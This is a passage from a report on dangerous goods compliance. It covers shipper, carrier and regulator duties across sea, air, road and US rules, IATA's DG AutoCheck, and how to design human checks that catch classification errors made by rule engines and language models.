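Inspecting every shipment that either system flags finds the most batteries but would require more than 120,000 inspections. Inspecting only those that both flag is manageable but misses 2,200 dangerous shipments. A carrier could open the shipments that both systems flag and ask for documents when only one does. The software should also check each X-ray alarm against the air waybill, because the shipper may have declared the battery.

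Multiplying the two suppliers' error rates assumes that the systems fail independently, and would probably underestimate how many shipments both miss. A shipper who gives a false description may also bury the batteries in dense cargo, and then both systems would miss the same shipment. The approver should therefore test both systems on the same shipments and count how often they fail together.

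## Who must check and sign, and what regulators require

A company keeps its legal duties even if the tool it uses has passed a test. The shipper remains responsible for the UN number whether the goods travel by sea, air or road. The rules for each mode differ more in who signs for the result and whether anyone else must check it before the goods move.

### Who classifies, signs and accepts

The table compares four regimes. The air column follows ICAO's Technical Instructions, which contain the detailed rules behind Annex 18. RID sets much the same duties for rail as ADR does for road. The American rules for all modes are in Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (49 CFR).

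| | Sea | Air | Road (ADR) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies | Shipper | Shipper | Consignor | Whoever offers the goods |
| Who signs | Shipper, and whoever packs the container | Shipper | No signed declaration | Shipper or its agent |
| Who accepts | Carrier or master, given signed documents | Airline, after completing a checklist | Carrier, after checking documents and looking for obvious defects | Carrier, with an acceptance check for air cargo |
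| Who needs training | Everyone with a duty in the chain | Everyone with a duty in the chain | The same, plus certificates for drivers and safety advisers | Every "hazmat employee" |
| Must a person decide? | A person must sign | A trained person must accept or reject | A certified adviser must oversee the company | A person must sign |
| Electronic documents | Allowed, with electronic signature | Allowed | Allowed if they are as good as paper in evidence | Signature need not be by hand, but most shipments must carry a shipping paper |
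| Is a software error an excuse? | No such provision | No such provision | No such provision | No, though reasonable care may prevent a penalty |

None of these regimes requires a human being to choose the UN number. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Shipper's responsibility* (2021) begins "The person shall class and describe the hazardous material", but a legal person can be a company, and a company may use any method that gives the right answer. But a government must approve the classification of some goods, including new explosives and organic peroxides that aren't already listed. A tool should refer all of these for government approval, since its user has no authority to decide their classification.

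At sea, the shipper signs a statement about the goods themselves. In the standard wording on the Belgian FPS Mobility and Transport's *Multimodal Dangerous Goods Form* (2022), the shipper declares that the contents are "fully and accurately described". According to the Swedish Transport Agency's *What is meant by a declaration on dangerous or polluting goods*, the shipper must also ensure that the shipment offered is the one declared. A clerk who has seen only a tool's output can't know whether the description is full and accurate or whether the shipment matches the declaration.

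The IMDG Code allows electronic documents to carry either an electronic signature or the authorised person's name in capitals. A booking system can therefore fill in a valid signature on a declaration that nobody has read. The approver should find out what the named person does before their name appears, and the system should add the name only after that person has confirmed the declaration.

The packer signs a separate certificate stating, among other things, that incompatible goods are not in the same container. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the British regulator, advises in *Container Packing Certificated on Dangerous Goods Notes* that when several customers share a container, the consolidator who secures the load and closes the doors should sign. The certificate covers all the dangerous goods inside, so a consignor who signs it takes responsibility for whatever others load later.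 If a booking tool fills in the packing certificate by default, a seller of pool chlorine could become responsible for acid that another customer loads.

According to the same guidance, the carrier may not take dangerous goods on board without the signed documents. The Code doesn't prescribe a checklist for examining them, although air transport rules require one. ADR requires neither a checklist nor the shipper's signature, and instead requires companies to appoint a safety adviser.

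Training is compulsory in all four regimes. Under the IMDG Code, ADR and the American rules, someone not yet trained may do the work only under the direct supervision of a trained person. The United States requires retraining at least every three years, and the air rules normally require it every two.

### Relying on someone else's information

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) writes the American rules and answers companies' questions about them in public letters. In one letter, PHMSA (2023) explains that a shipper may rely on information from an earlier offeror (a party that offered the goods for transport), unless the shipper knows the information is wrong or a reasonable person using reasonable care would know.

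A software supplier that never handles the goods isn't an offeror, so the provision doesn't appear to cover advice from its tool. It may cover the safety data sheet the tool uses, if the sheet came from the party that first shipped the product. ADR similarly lets a consignor rely on some information from other participants, but it lists participants such as packers, loaders and carriers, and doesn't include software suppliers.

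A good tool can also remove this protection. Suppose it warns a clerk that the water content on a data sheet for pool chlorine conflicts with the UN number, and the clerk dismisses the warning. If the goods then travel as UN 1748, the shipper can hardly claim that nobody could have known, because the warning is in the log. An operator therefore shouldn't switch on such warnings until it has enough trained staff to deal with them.

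According to a PHMSA letter, a shipper who knows that a material also has a hazard that the official table doesn't list must add that hazard to the label and shipping paper. The letter makes exceptions for some entries, including materials that the agency has classified by approval. A tool that only looks up rows in the table can therefore reproduce them correctly and still leave its user in breach.

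American rules don't require proof of the classification to travel with the goods, but investigators can ask for it later. The shipper should keep the data sheet, any test results and the reasons for the classification. A chatbot's answer alone would be poor evidence, because it doesn't show that anyone checked it against the product.

### American letters on classification software

PHMSA's *Interpretation Response #21-0089* (2021) is the closest any regulator has come to ruling on a tool that predicts classifications. Molecule Corp. had built software that assigned a UN number, shipping name, class and packing group to any new chemical formulation, based on the company's past data, including its own laboratory tests. PHMSA replied that the rules don't forbid such software, but that the software can't replace a test the rules require.

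PHMSA wrote in its letter that it saw no problem with the tool provided that its answers complied with the regulations. It also wrote that the letter is neither a validation nor a certification, so a supplier who calls a tool "PHMSA approved" because of a letter like this is wrong. PHMSA had only a description of the method and reported no error rate.

In one of two later letters on training, Foster (2023), a PHMSA official, confirmed that staff who must use particular software to classify materials or produce shipping papers need training on it. The question came from the training manager at WMG, a supplier of software for radioactive waste shipments, who stood to benefit from that answer.

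In *Request for Clarification Regarding Software‑Specific Training Requirements Under 49 CFR 172.704*, Hewitt (2026) asked on behalf of the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California whether people who only enter data into software still need recurring training on it. The plant uses spreadsheets with fixed formulas for simple items and a supplier's program to classify more complicated or more radioactive ones. Staff follow written steps and can't change the logic. The plant verifies each software update before using it and revises the written steps to match.

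PHMSA's *Interpretation Response #26-0041* (2026), dated 19 August, bases the need for hazardous materials training on what the employee is responsible for. An employee who only copies data and makes no regulatory decisions generally doesn't need the training, but one who uses software to classify goods and is responsible for the accuracy of the result does. If an approved procedure dictates every input and every verification step, training on the procedure is enough.

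For specialised tools, the training must enable the user to enter data correctly and "recognize if the software is producing an error or an illogical result". The user therefore needs to understand the classifications as well as the software. For example, a clerk can't recognise UN 1748 as illogical for hydrated pool chlorine without knowing how the entries differ.

The letter does not cover language models, but its reasoning can be extended to them. A clerk who accepts or rejects a model's suggested UN number is making a regulatory decision, even if the job title is "data entry". PHMSA exempts general-purpose tools such as web browsers when people use them for reference. Once the clerk uses a chatbot's answers to fill in declarations, the chatbot is serving as a classification tool, and the employer would be safer to treat it as one than to claim the exemption because it runs in a browser.

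A written procedure is also harder to apply to a chatbot, whose answers vary, than to a spreadsheet, where users can learn one correct sequence of steps. The procedure can specify the question put to the chatbot and the checks that follow, but not the reply, so the checks have to work for any answer the model might give.

### A signature, a checklist and an adviser

The three designs place checks for errors at different points. Sea transport relies mainly on the shipper to complete the declaration correctly and on a responsible person to sign it. In air transport, a second company checks the declaration and the packages before accepting them. On road and rail, the safety adviser monitors the company's procedures but doesn't have to see every shipment.

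The air check is the most thorough for individual shipments. According to Compliance Training Online's *IATA Acceptance Checklist*, the airline must verify, among other things, that the quantity in each package is within the limit and that the package markings agree with the declaration. According to the same source, if any answer is "No", the airline rejects the shipment and returns the checklist to the shipper with the errors marked. The airline must also be able to identify the employee who did the check.

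The duty applies when the first airline accepts the goods, and later airlines need not repeat the full check. An older working paper at ICAO justified such an arrangement on the grounds that, before later flights, staff need to look only for possible changes, such as a missing label or a damaged package. An error in the original classification is not such a change, so if the first airline misses it, later ones will probably miss it too.

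ADR and RID require companies that consign, carry, pack, load or unload dangerous goods to appoint at least one safety adviser, with some exemptions. The adviser must pass an examination and hold a certificate, which is valid for five years. The adviser's duties include monitoring how the company identifies dangerous goods, checking that staff have the right training, and writing an annual report for management. The adviser may be an employee or an outside consultant, and the head of the company remains responsible.

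The checks that might catch a classification tool's error differ by mode of transport. Suppose the tool leaves out the corrosive subsidiary hazard of a product whose entry in the list includes one. An airline's checker should catch this by comparing the declaration with the list. A sea carrier may catch it too, especially with a rule engine, but the Code doesn't require the comparison. On the road, the adviser may never see the shipment.

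If the tool chooses UN 1748 for the hydrated pool chlorine and the shipper prints the labels to match, the declaration, the packages and the list will all agree, so the airline's checker will probably accept the shipment. The road adviser is more likely to find the fault, because a review of the company's procedures could show that the tool never prompts for the water content. Fixing the tool would then correct every later shipment, though perhaps only after months of wrong ones.

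Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how many errors each design catches. The documentation deficiency rate from port inspections isn't comparable with airlines' rejection rate for declarations, because port inspectors select a few containers and airlines check every declared shipment.

The sea rules don't stop a carrier from using all three. It can keep the signed declaration, give its booking staff a checklist modelled on the air checklist, and appoint someone to review the tool's errors each month. If the company also works under ADR, its safety adviser is an obvious choice, since the job already includes monitoring the identification of dangerous goods.

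### What DG AutoCheck does and what staff still do

DG AutoCheck is an automated checking tool in daily use, made by IATA, which also publishes the Dangerous Goods Regulations, the industry's working version of the ICAO rules. According to *IATA DG AutoCheck* (Careen, 2023), the software compares the shipper's declaration with all the relevant provisions of the current edition of the Regulations, including the extra requirements of individual countries and airlines. Judging by this description, its core is a rule engine, with text recognition to read paper documents.

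IATA's *DG AutoCheck Implementation Requirements* (2021) divides the work into four steps.

| Step | The software | The staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the declaration | Turns a scan into text | Back-office staff correct the text to match the paper |
| Document check | Compares the data with the regulations and flags failures | Acceptance staff complete the check, ideally in one central office |
| Package inspection | Shows the marks and labels that should appear | Acceptance staff look at the real packages in the warehouse |
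| Decision | Records the answers and produces a report | Acceptance staff accept or reject the shipment |

Errors can easily enter at the first step. IATA warns that text recognition isn't fully reliable and that the software doesn't support handwriting. Suppose a declaration gives 8 kg of hydrated calcium hypochlorite in packing group II, and the scan turns the 8 into a 3. The package now appears to be under the 5 kg limit for passenger aircraft, so the rule engine will pass it, having applied the limit correctly to the wrong quantity.

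Back-office staff must copy the paper declaration exactly, including its mistakes. If they correct a packing group on the screen, the software will approve a declaration that is still wrong on paper. A tester should compare the final record with the paper original, checking UN numbers, packing groups and quantities character by character.

IATA makes the acceptance staff responsible for the decision. Each user logs in to the software under their own name, and nobody can change the answers after confirming the result. One trained person may check the documents centrally while another inspects the packages and signs off at the airport. The second person relies on the first person's work and on the software, so the operator should make clear what each of them is vouching for.

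The software does not inspect the goods. It can show that a package needs a class 8 label, but an employee has to check that the label is there, and neither the software nor the employee tests the contents.

In a March press release, IATA (2026) reports that DG AutoCheck has completed more than one million checks since its launch in 2019, over a third of them in 2025. IATA also claims that the product "dramatically eliminates human error", but the number of checks is not evidence of that, and the release includes no count of wrong passes or false alarms.

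According to the release, 95 per cent of dangerous goods declarations still arrive on paper. Most users therefore still depend on scanning and correction. IATA's new DG Digital feature addresses this by letting the shipper create the declaration electronically and correct faults before handing over the goods. It covers more than 3,800 dangerous items and makes the scan unnecessary.

### The Japanese trial

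IATA tried digital declarations in Japan in 2025 with All Nippon Airways, Japan Airlines and six freight forwarders. Airlines rejected 0.5 per cent of the dangerous goods shipments, against a global average of 4.5 per cent for incomplete or inaccurate declarations. A lower rate is plausible, because software can easily detect an empty field or an impossible packing group before the goods leave the forwarder.

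IATA doesn't give the number of shipments in the trial, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference. The smallest trial that could give a rejection rate of 0.5 per cent after rounding is 182 shipments with one rejection. If the true rate had been 4.5 per cent and the shipments were independent, the chance of one rejection or none in a trial of that size would be about 0.2 per cent. But the trial had only six forwarders, so many of the shipments may have been repeats of the same products, which would weaken the evidence.

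The larger problem is that the six forwarders may have been better than the world average before they joined. If airlines had been rejecting 1 per cent of their declarations (an invented figure), the new system halved that rate, which is useful but much less than a ninefold improvement. The staff also knew they were taking part in a trial and may have taken more care. IATA, which sells the product, reports neither an earlier rejection rate for the same forwarders nor results from a control group that kept using paper.

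A rejection rate also differs from an error rate because it leaves out wrong declarations that the airline accepted, and a weaker acceptance check would lower it. IATA's *Digitize Dangerous Goods Compliance End-to-End* promotes a "single compliance engine" for shippers, forwarders, handlers and airlines. If a wrong rule in that engine lets a wrong declaration through the shipper's check, the same rule will let it through the airline's check, and the rejection statistics will count the shipment as a success.

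The figure also doesn't separate critical errors from minor ones. A missing telephone number and a missing subsidiary hazard can each lead to a rejection, and IATA doesn't say which kind of error the trial reduced.

A better trial would randomly assign shipments from the same forwarders to paper or digital declarations. Experts who didn't know the original format would then check a sample of the accepted declarations against the product data. The report would give the number of shipments and count critical and minor errors separately. Until someone publishes such a trial, an airline can treat the Japanese result as a reason to try the product, but shouldn't use 0.5 per cent in its safety calculations.

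### Whether the EU AI Act treats these tools as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU laws listed in Annex I require an outside body's approval.

Annex III covers safety components in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. It doesn't list the classification of dangerous goods, cargo acceptance or ship stowage. A program that proposes a UN number to a booking clerk would therefore normally fall outside the high-risk group, even though a wrong answer could lead to a fire.

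Software inside approved ship's equipment or an airport X-ray scanner comes closer to being covered by the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Annex I lists the laws on marine equipment and aviation security, but in a section to which most of the Act, including its duty of human oversight, doesn't apply directly. The European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws.

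A tool could also become high-risk if an operator uses it to manage staff. Annex III lists AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If a carrier's AI system scores clerks on how they handle alerts, that function may be high-risk even though the cargo screening isn't.

This is a reading of the Act's text, since the Commission doesn't appear to have ruled on dangerous goods tools. A supplier who claims that its product is "not high-risk" may well be right, but this is a legal category and doesn't measure how often the product is wrong. The supplier of a chatbot that isn't high-risk must still make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

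If a tool were high-risk, Article 14 would require its designers to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its answer
- stop it safely

A companion provision, Article 26, requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a booking tool, the clerk would need the power to hold the booking and would need to see the water content and chlorine figure behind a proposed UN number, since an "Approve" button with no supporting data would be hard to defend.

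Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the person must catch. It requires two people to confirm each result only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. A company could therefore write an Article 14 procedure that looks complete but catches few errors.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay doesn't affect the shipper's existing duty to declare the goods correctly.

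### Official guidance on AI

As of October 2026, the IMO, the UN's dangerous goods experts, coast guards and aviation authorities appear to have issued no guidance on using AI to classify, accept or stow dangerous goods. They have worked on related subjects, and a supplier could easily make that work sound more relevant than it is.

The IMO's safety committee adopted Amendment 43-26 and a code for autonomous ships at the same session in May 2026. The code covers operating ships, and none of the changes that DNV highlights in the amendment concerns AI. IRClass' *IMO's Sub Committee on Carriage of Cargoes & Containers (CCC)* (2025) reports that the committee's cargo sub-committee finalised guidelines on hydrogen and ammonia as ship fuels at its September 2025 meeting.

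A United Nations group on vehicle regulations is drafting a reference document on AI. At its June 2026 meeting, the group limited the document's use cases to driving functions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, but they aren't specific to dangerous goods.

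A policy that the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued in August covers only its own staff's use of AI. In *Hazardous Materials* (2025), a notice published that December, PHMSA asks how the rules should change for drones, driverless trucks and other highly automated transport. A vehicle with nobody on board has nobody to hand the shipping paper to a firefighter, so PHMSA is considering electronic shipping papers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Such a change could speed up the move away from paper, but an electronic document can contain the wrong UN number as easily as a paper one.

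The US Coast Guard manual on container inspections dates from 2019, before shippers could ask a chatbot for a UN number. An older industry guide, published by IIMS for an earlier edition of the Code, is still relevant. It says that people at each stage need enough expertise to validate what appears on the screen, however sophisticated electronic tools become.

For now, an approver has to apply the ordinary duties to classify, sign, accept and train, and can use PHMSA's letters as the closest official interpretation of how those duties apply to software. If a supplier claims its product meets "IMO requirements for AI" in dangerous goods work, the approver should ask for the document number.

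## Designing a human check that catches the tool's errors

Suppose a tool gives 10,000 answers, and 2 per cent of them, or 200, contain a critical error. A checker who catches 90 per cent of these errors lets 20 through. One who has come to rely on the tool and catches only 60 per cent lets 80 through. Both would satisfy an approval that requires only that "a trained person reviews every answer". The approver therefore has to measure the catch rate, which is *c* in the earlier formula for the tool's error limit.

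A better tool can also make the checker less effective. Suppose the supplier cuts the critical error rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent, and the checker, who now seldom finds an error, goes from catching 90 per cent of them to 60 per cent. In 10,000 cases, the tool now makes 50 critical errors instead of 200, but 20 still get through, the same number as before.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the share of errors that dangerous goods staff catch. IATA says that accepting declarations manually "leaves room for human error" but gives no figure. The available measurements come from other fields, mainly medicine and airport security.

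### How often people follow wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias measure how often people follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

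| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of physicians trained to use AI. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course and could choose to consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, which about 70 per cent did. The physicians whose version of ChatGPT's advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

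Other studies found less over-reliance on AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of cases and West Point cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that did find it used paid online workers who had no stake in what they were judging.

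A booking clerk can usually find the right answer in the Code and the data sheet, which is an advantage over a radiologist. But the clerk has less time per case and uses a tool that is nearly always right. Given these differences, the experiments make automation bias a reasonable worry at a booking desk, but their percentages can't be used as the share of errors the desk will catch.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

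People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells on average, although they knew the proportion in advance. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports the same pattern in baggage screening, with lower detection and quicker "nothing there" answers when 2 per cent of images contain a target than when 50 per cent do.

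The effect is hard to reduce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including a forced delay before people could answer and live feedback on which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. A booking system that greys out the "Approve" button for ten seconds would probably do little good.

Errors at a booking desk can be far rarer than the targets in these experiments. A carrier with 20,000 dangerous goods bookings a year handles about 80 per working day. If the tool makes a critical error in 0.1 per cent of bookings, one occurs every 12 or 13 working days, and each of three clerks handles about seven a year.

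Checking a document differs somewhat from searching a picture, because a clerk who has to confirm a fixed list of fields has less chance to stop looking early. The effect may therefore be smaller, but nobody seems to have tested whether it is.

### What airports do about it

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of real bags. When screeners see a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was projected. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three reasons for using it: it makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback that real threats almost never provide, and measures their performance.

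In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They asked how many projected threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners instead of chance. On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 projected threats per screener, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone's job.

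They also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on projected threats also did better on these tests. But they caught only 79 per cent of the covert items, a lower rate than for projected ones. Projected threats can therefore show whether detection is rising or falling, but they overstate how good it is.

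A booking desk can do the same with seeded cases. Ten a week among 400 real bookings would roughly match the proportion at the airport, where the system aimed to put a projected threat in 2.9 per cent of bags. Each of three clerks would see about 167 a year. By the airport's figures, that is too few to judge one clerk fairly but plenty to judge the desk as a whole.

Seeded cases also need to cover every kind of error. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, where one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 trials that were known to contain a T, each followed by feedback, improved detection of the rare real ones without more false alarms. In a second experiment, the students looked for both T and O. When all the added trials contained the same letter, detection of the other didn't improve. A desk that seeds only wrong UN numbers may get no better at noticing a missing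 segregation group.

Checkers might also catch more errors if more of the cases they get feedback on contained errors. In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells from 20 to 50 per cent in the cases that gave feedback, while keeping it at 20 per cent in the real work. Participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. A desk could run a short weekly practice set in which half of the cases contain errors, but should expect more needless queries afterwards.

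### Comparing designs

The table applies invented figures to the 10,000 answers, which contain 200 critical errors in total. It shows what a carrier would have to measure before choosing among the designs, but it is not evidence for any of them.

| Design | Assumed performance | Errors left | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk reviews the tool's answer | Catches 60%, 3 minutes each | 80 | 500 |
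| Clerk decides before seeing it | Catches 90%, 9 minutes each | 20 | 1,500 |
| Clerk sees the Code text beside it | Catches 75%, 4 minutes each | 50 | 667 |
| Rule engine, then clerk | Engine catches 120, clerk 60% of the rest | 32 | 500 |
| Two clerks review separately | Each catches 60%, three quarters of their misses coincide | 60 | 1,000 |
| Clerk decides first, but only on 2,000 referred cases | These hold 120 of the errors, and the clerk catches 90% | 92 | 300 |

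### Deciding before seeing the advice

A clerk who works out the UN number before seeing the tool's proposal can't copy it. Disagreements between the two answers then reveal the clerk's errors as well as the tool's. The drawback is that the tool saves no time, because the clerk still does the whole job.

AI advice can still introduce errors when people see it only after making their own judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate from a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 38 are about 7 per cent of all assessments. Because that total includes cases where the advice was sound, the pathologists must have followed more than 7 per cent of the wrong advice.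 Time pressure didn't change the 7 per cent rate, but it made the resulting errors bigger.

A clerk who disagrees with the tool shouldn't be free to switch to its answer. The booking should go to a second person, who sees both answers without knowing which is the tool's.

The check can be shorter for products where a few facts determine the entry. With calcium hypochlorite, the clerk could type in the available chlorine, the water content and whether the product is corrosive before seeing the proposed UN number. This makes the clerk open the data sheet. A general instruction to stop and think again may not be enough. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial in which a method of that kind, cognitive forcing, failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

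### Showing the Code text beside the answer

People check more when checking is easy. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants reviewed an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort. A clerk who has to open a separate program and find the right page will sometimes skip the check.

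The source also helps people notice what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed clinical notes without the source document and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. A missing segregation group is also an omission, and nothing on the screen looks wrong. The display should have a box for every required field, which stays visibly empty if the tool supplied nothing.

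The weakness of this design is that the Code text will match a wrong UN number as closely as the right one. For pool chlorine, the clerk also needs to see the neighbouring entries that the tool rejected and the line of the data sheet that gives the water content. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of data extraction from ultrasound reports, likewise recommends linking each extracted value to its source text, so that reviewers can check the meaning without rereading the whole report.

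### Why a model's citation is not verification

When a language model adds "see the IMDG Code, chapter 7.2" to an answer, the reference comes from the same process that produced the answer. Models recall the Code's sections poorly, so the reference may be wrong even when the answer is right. A wrong answer can also come with a correct reference. Suppose an answer allows 60-litre drums of an acid and an alkali to share a container and cites the exception for class 8. The exception exists but covers only packages of up to 30 litres, so a clerk who checks only that the passage exists will approve the load.

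A model can misread the Code even when it has been given the text, and asking it to check its own answer is a weak safeguard. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a checking error were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right. At that ratio, for example, a model that wrongly rejected 2 per cent of its right answers would accept about 53 per cent of its wrong ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) left self-checking out of its comparison because the checker inherits the biases that caused the mistake.

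Separate AI checkers also have trouble detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the best checkers found 24.6 to 36.9 per cent of the facts that researchers had removed from clinical notes.

To verify an answer, the clerk or a separate program has to fetch the passage from the operator's own copy of the Code, in the edition that applies to the shipment. The clerk then compares the passage's conditions with the facts about the goods. In the acid and alkali example, that means finding the package size on the booking.

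### Using a rule engine to check a language model

A rule engine applies the same rules to every booking and takes almost no staff time. It is well suited to catching some of the mistakes that language models make. In *Who Fails Where?*, a model extracted dates with 97.3 per cent accuracy and numbers with 92.7 per cent, and its errors in those fields were mostly mechanical ones that rules could detect. Its accuracy was lower on fields with fixed categories (77.3 per cent) and on free text (80.0 per cent), where the entries were properly formed but had the wrong meaning. *Who Fails Where?* assigns those errors to a person.

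With dangerous goods too, the engine does not catch declarations that are wrong but consistent, or errors that no rule covers, so the clerk has to check for these.

In the table, the engine removes 120 of the 200 errors, and the 80 that remain are rarer and harder for the clerk to see. The clerk may also see the engine's green tick and assume the work is done. If the clerk's catch rate then falls from 60 to 40 per cent, 48 errors get through instead of 32. The operator should measure the clerk's catch rate with the engine running, using cases seeded with errors that the engine misses.

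### Two people checking separately

If two clerks each catch 60 per cent of the errors, and what one misses is independent of what the other misses, together they catch 84 per cent. But both have the same training, use the same documents and expect the same tool to be right, so they will often miss the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues, for doctors and language models, that a second reader adds safety only when the two don't fail on the same cases. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments on double checking. One found that it reduced the rare-target effect (people miss more targets when targets are rare), and the other didn't.

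How the desk combines the two verdicts matters more than it might seem. With three checkers and a majority vote, the chance of catching an error is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance that one checker catches it. This is below *p* whenever *p* is less than half. The students who missed 51.1 per cent of cancerous cells had a *p* of 0.489, and a vote of three such people would catch 48.3 per cent, slightly fewer than one person alone. Epping and colleagues saw this happen with votes of seven. If an objection from either of two checkers is enough to hold a case, two independent people with the same *p* would catch 74 per cent.

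A booking desk should use that rule, although it produces more false alarms and doubles the hours spent on checking. The second clerk must not see the first one's verdict. Given the extra work, it makes sense to keep double checks for the cargo that could do the most damage.

### Referring only some cases

Most desks don't have time to check every booking fully. Sending only the hazardous and uncertain ones to a person focuses staff time where checking matters most, but leaves errors in the other bookings unchecked.

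The hazard half of the rule is easy to write as a list of UN numbers and names. Because the tool may get the UN number wrong, the software should search the customer's original documents, as well as the tool's output, for the listed names, including trade names.

Uncertainty is harder to detect, because a language model has no reliable internal signal of it. If a supplier offers a confidence score, the operator has to test whether answers marked "95 per cent sure" are right 95 per cent of the time. *The Verification Tax* (2026) argues that this test gets harder as models improve. If the scores are to be checked to a precision proportional to the error rate, the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of that rate, so halving the error rate requires at least four times as many cases.

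Signals from outside the model are more useful, such as a missing fact, two sections of a data sheet that contradict each other, a rule engine failure, or different answers on repeated runs. Ratings from other models can also serve as a signal. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, and it had errors in half the cases, far more than a clerk would meet.

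Someone should also check a sample of the cases that raise no signals, however good the signals are. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of an American food benefit programme. When the AI flagged only 60 per cent of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the error target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did so by adding ordinary review. With perfect flagging, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review made the result depend less on the AI because it could find errors the AI missed.

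### A routing plan for one desk

All figures in this plan are assumptions. The carrier with 20,000 dangerous goods bookings a year has 400 in an average week. It uses a language model followed by a rule engine. Three trained clerks each have 25 hours a week for checking, and a dangerous goods specialist has 20.

| Route | Bookings a week | Check | Clerk hours | Specialist hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
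| High hazard | 20 | Specialist classifies without the tool (24 minutes), clerk checks separately (15 minutes) | 5 | 8 |
| Uncertain | 100 | Clerk decides before seeing the tool's answer (15 minutes), specialist settles about 18 disagreements | 25 | 3 |
| Routine | 280 | Clerk compares the answer with the data sheet and the Code text (6 minutes), specialist classifies ten again without seeing the result | 28 | 2.5 |
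| Seeded | 10 extra | As for the route they imitate | 1 | 1.5 to prepare |
| Total | 400 real | | 59 of 75 | 15 of 20 |

Ordinary software assigns each booking a review route before the language model reads anything. The high-hazard list contains calcium hypochlorite, explosives, organic peroxides and any other goods that have caused the carrier trouble. A booking is uncertain if it has an N.O.S. name, a claimed exception or missing facts. A rule engine failure, or a change of answer between repeated runs, can later move a routine booking up to the uncertain route.

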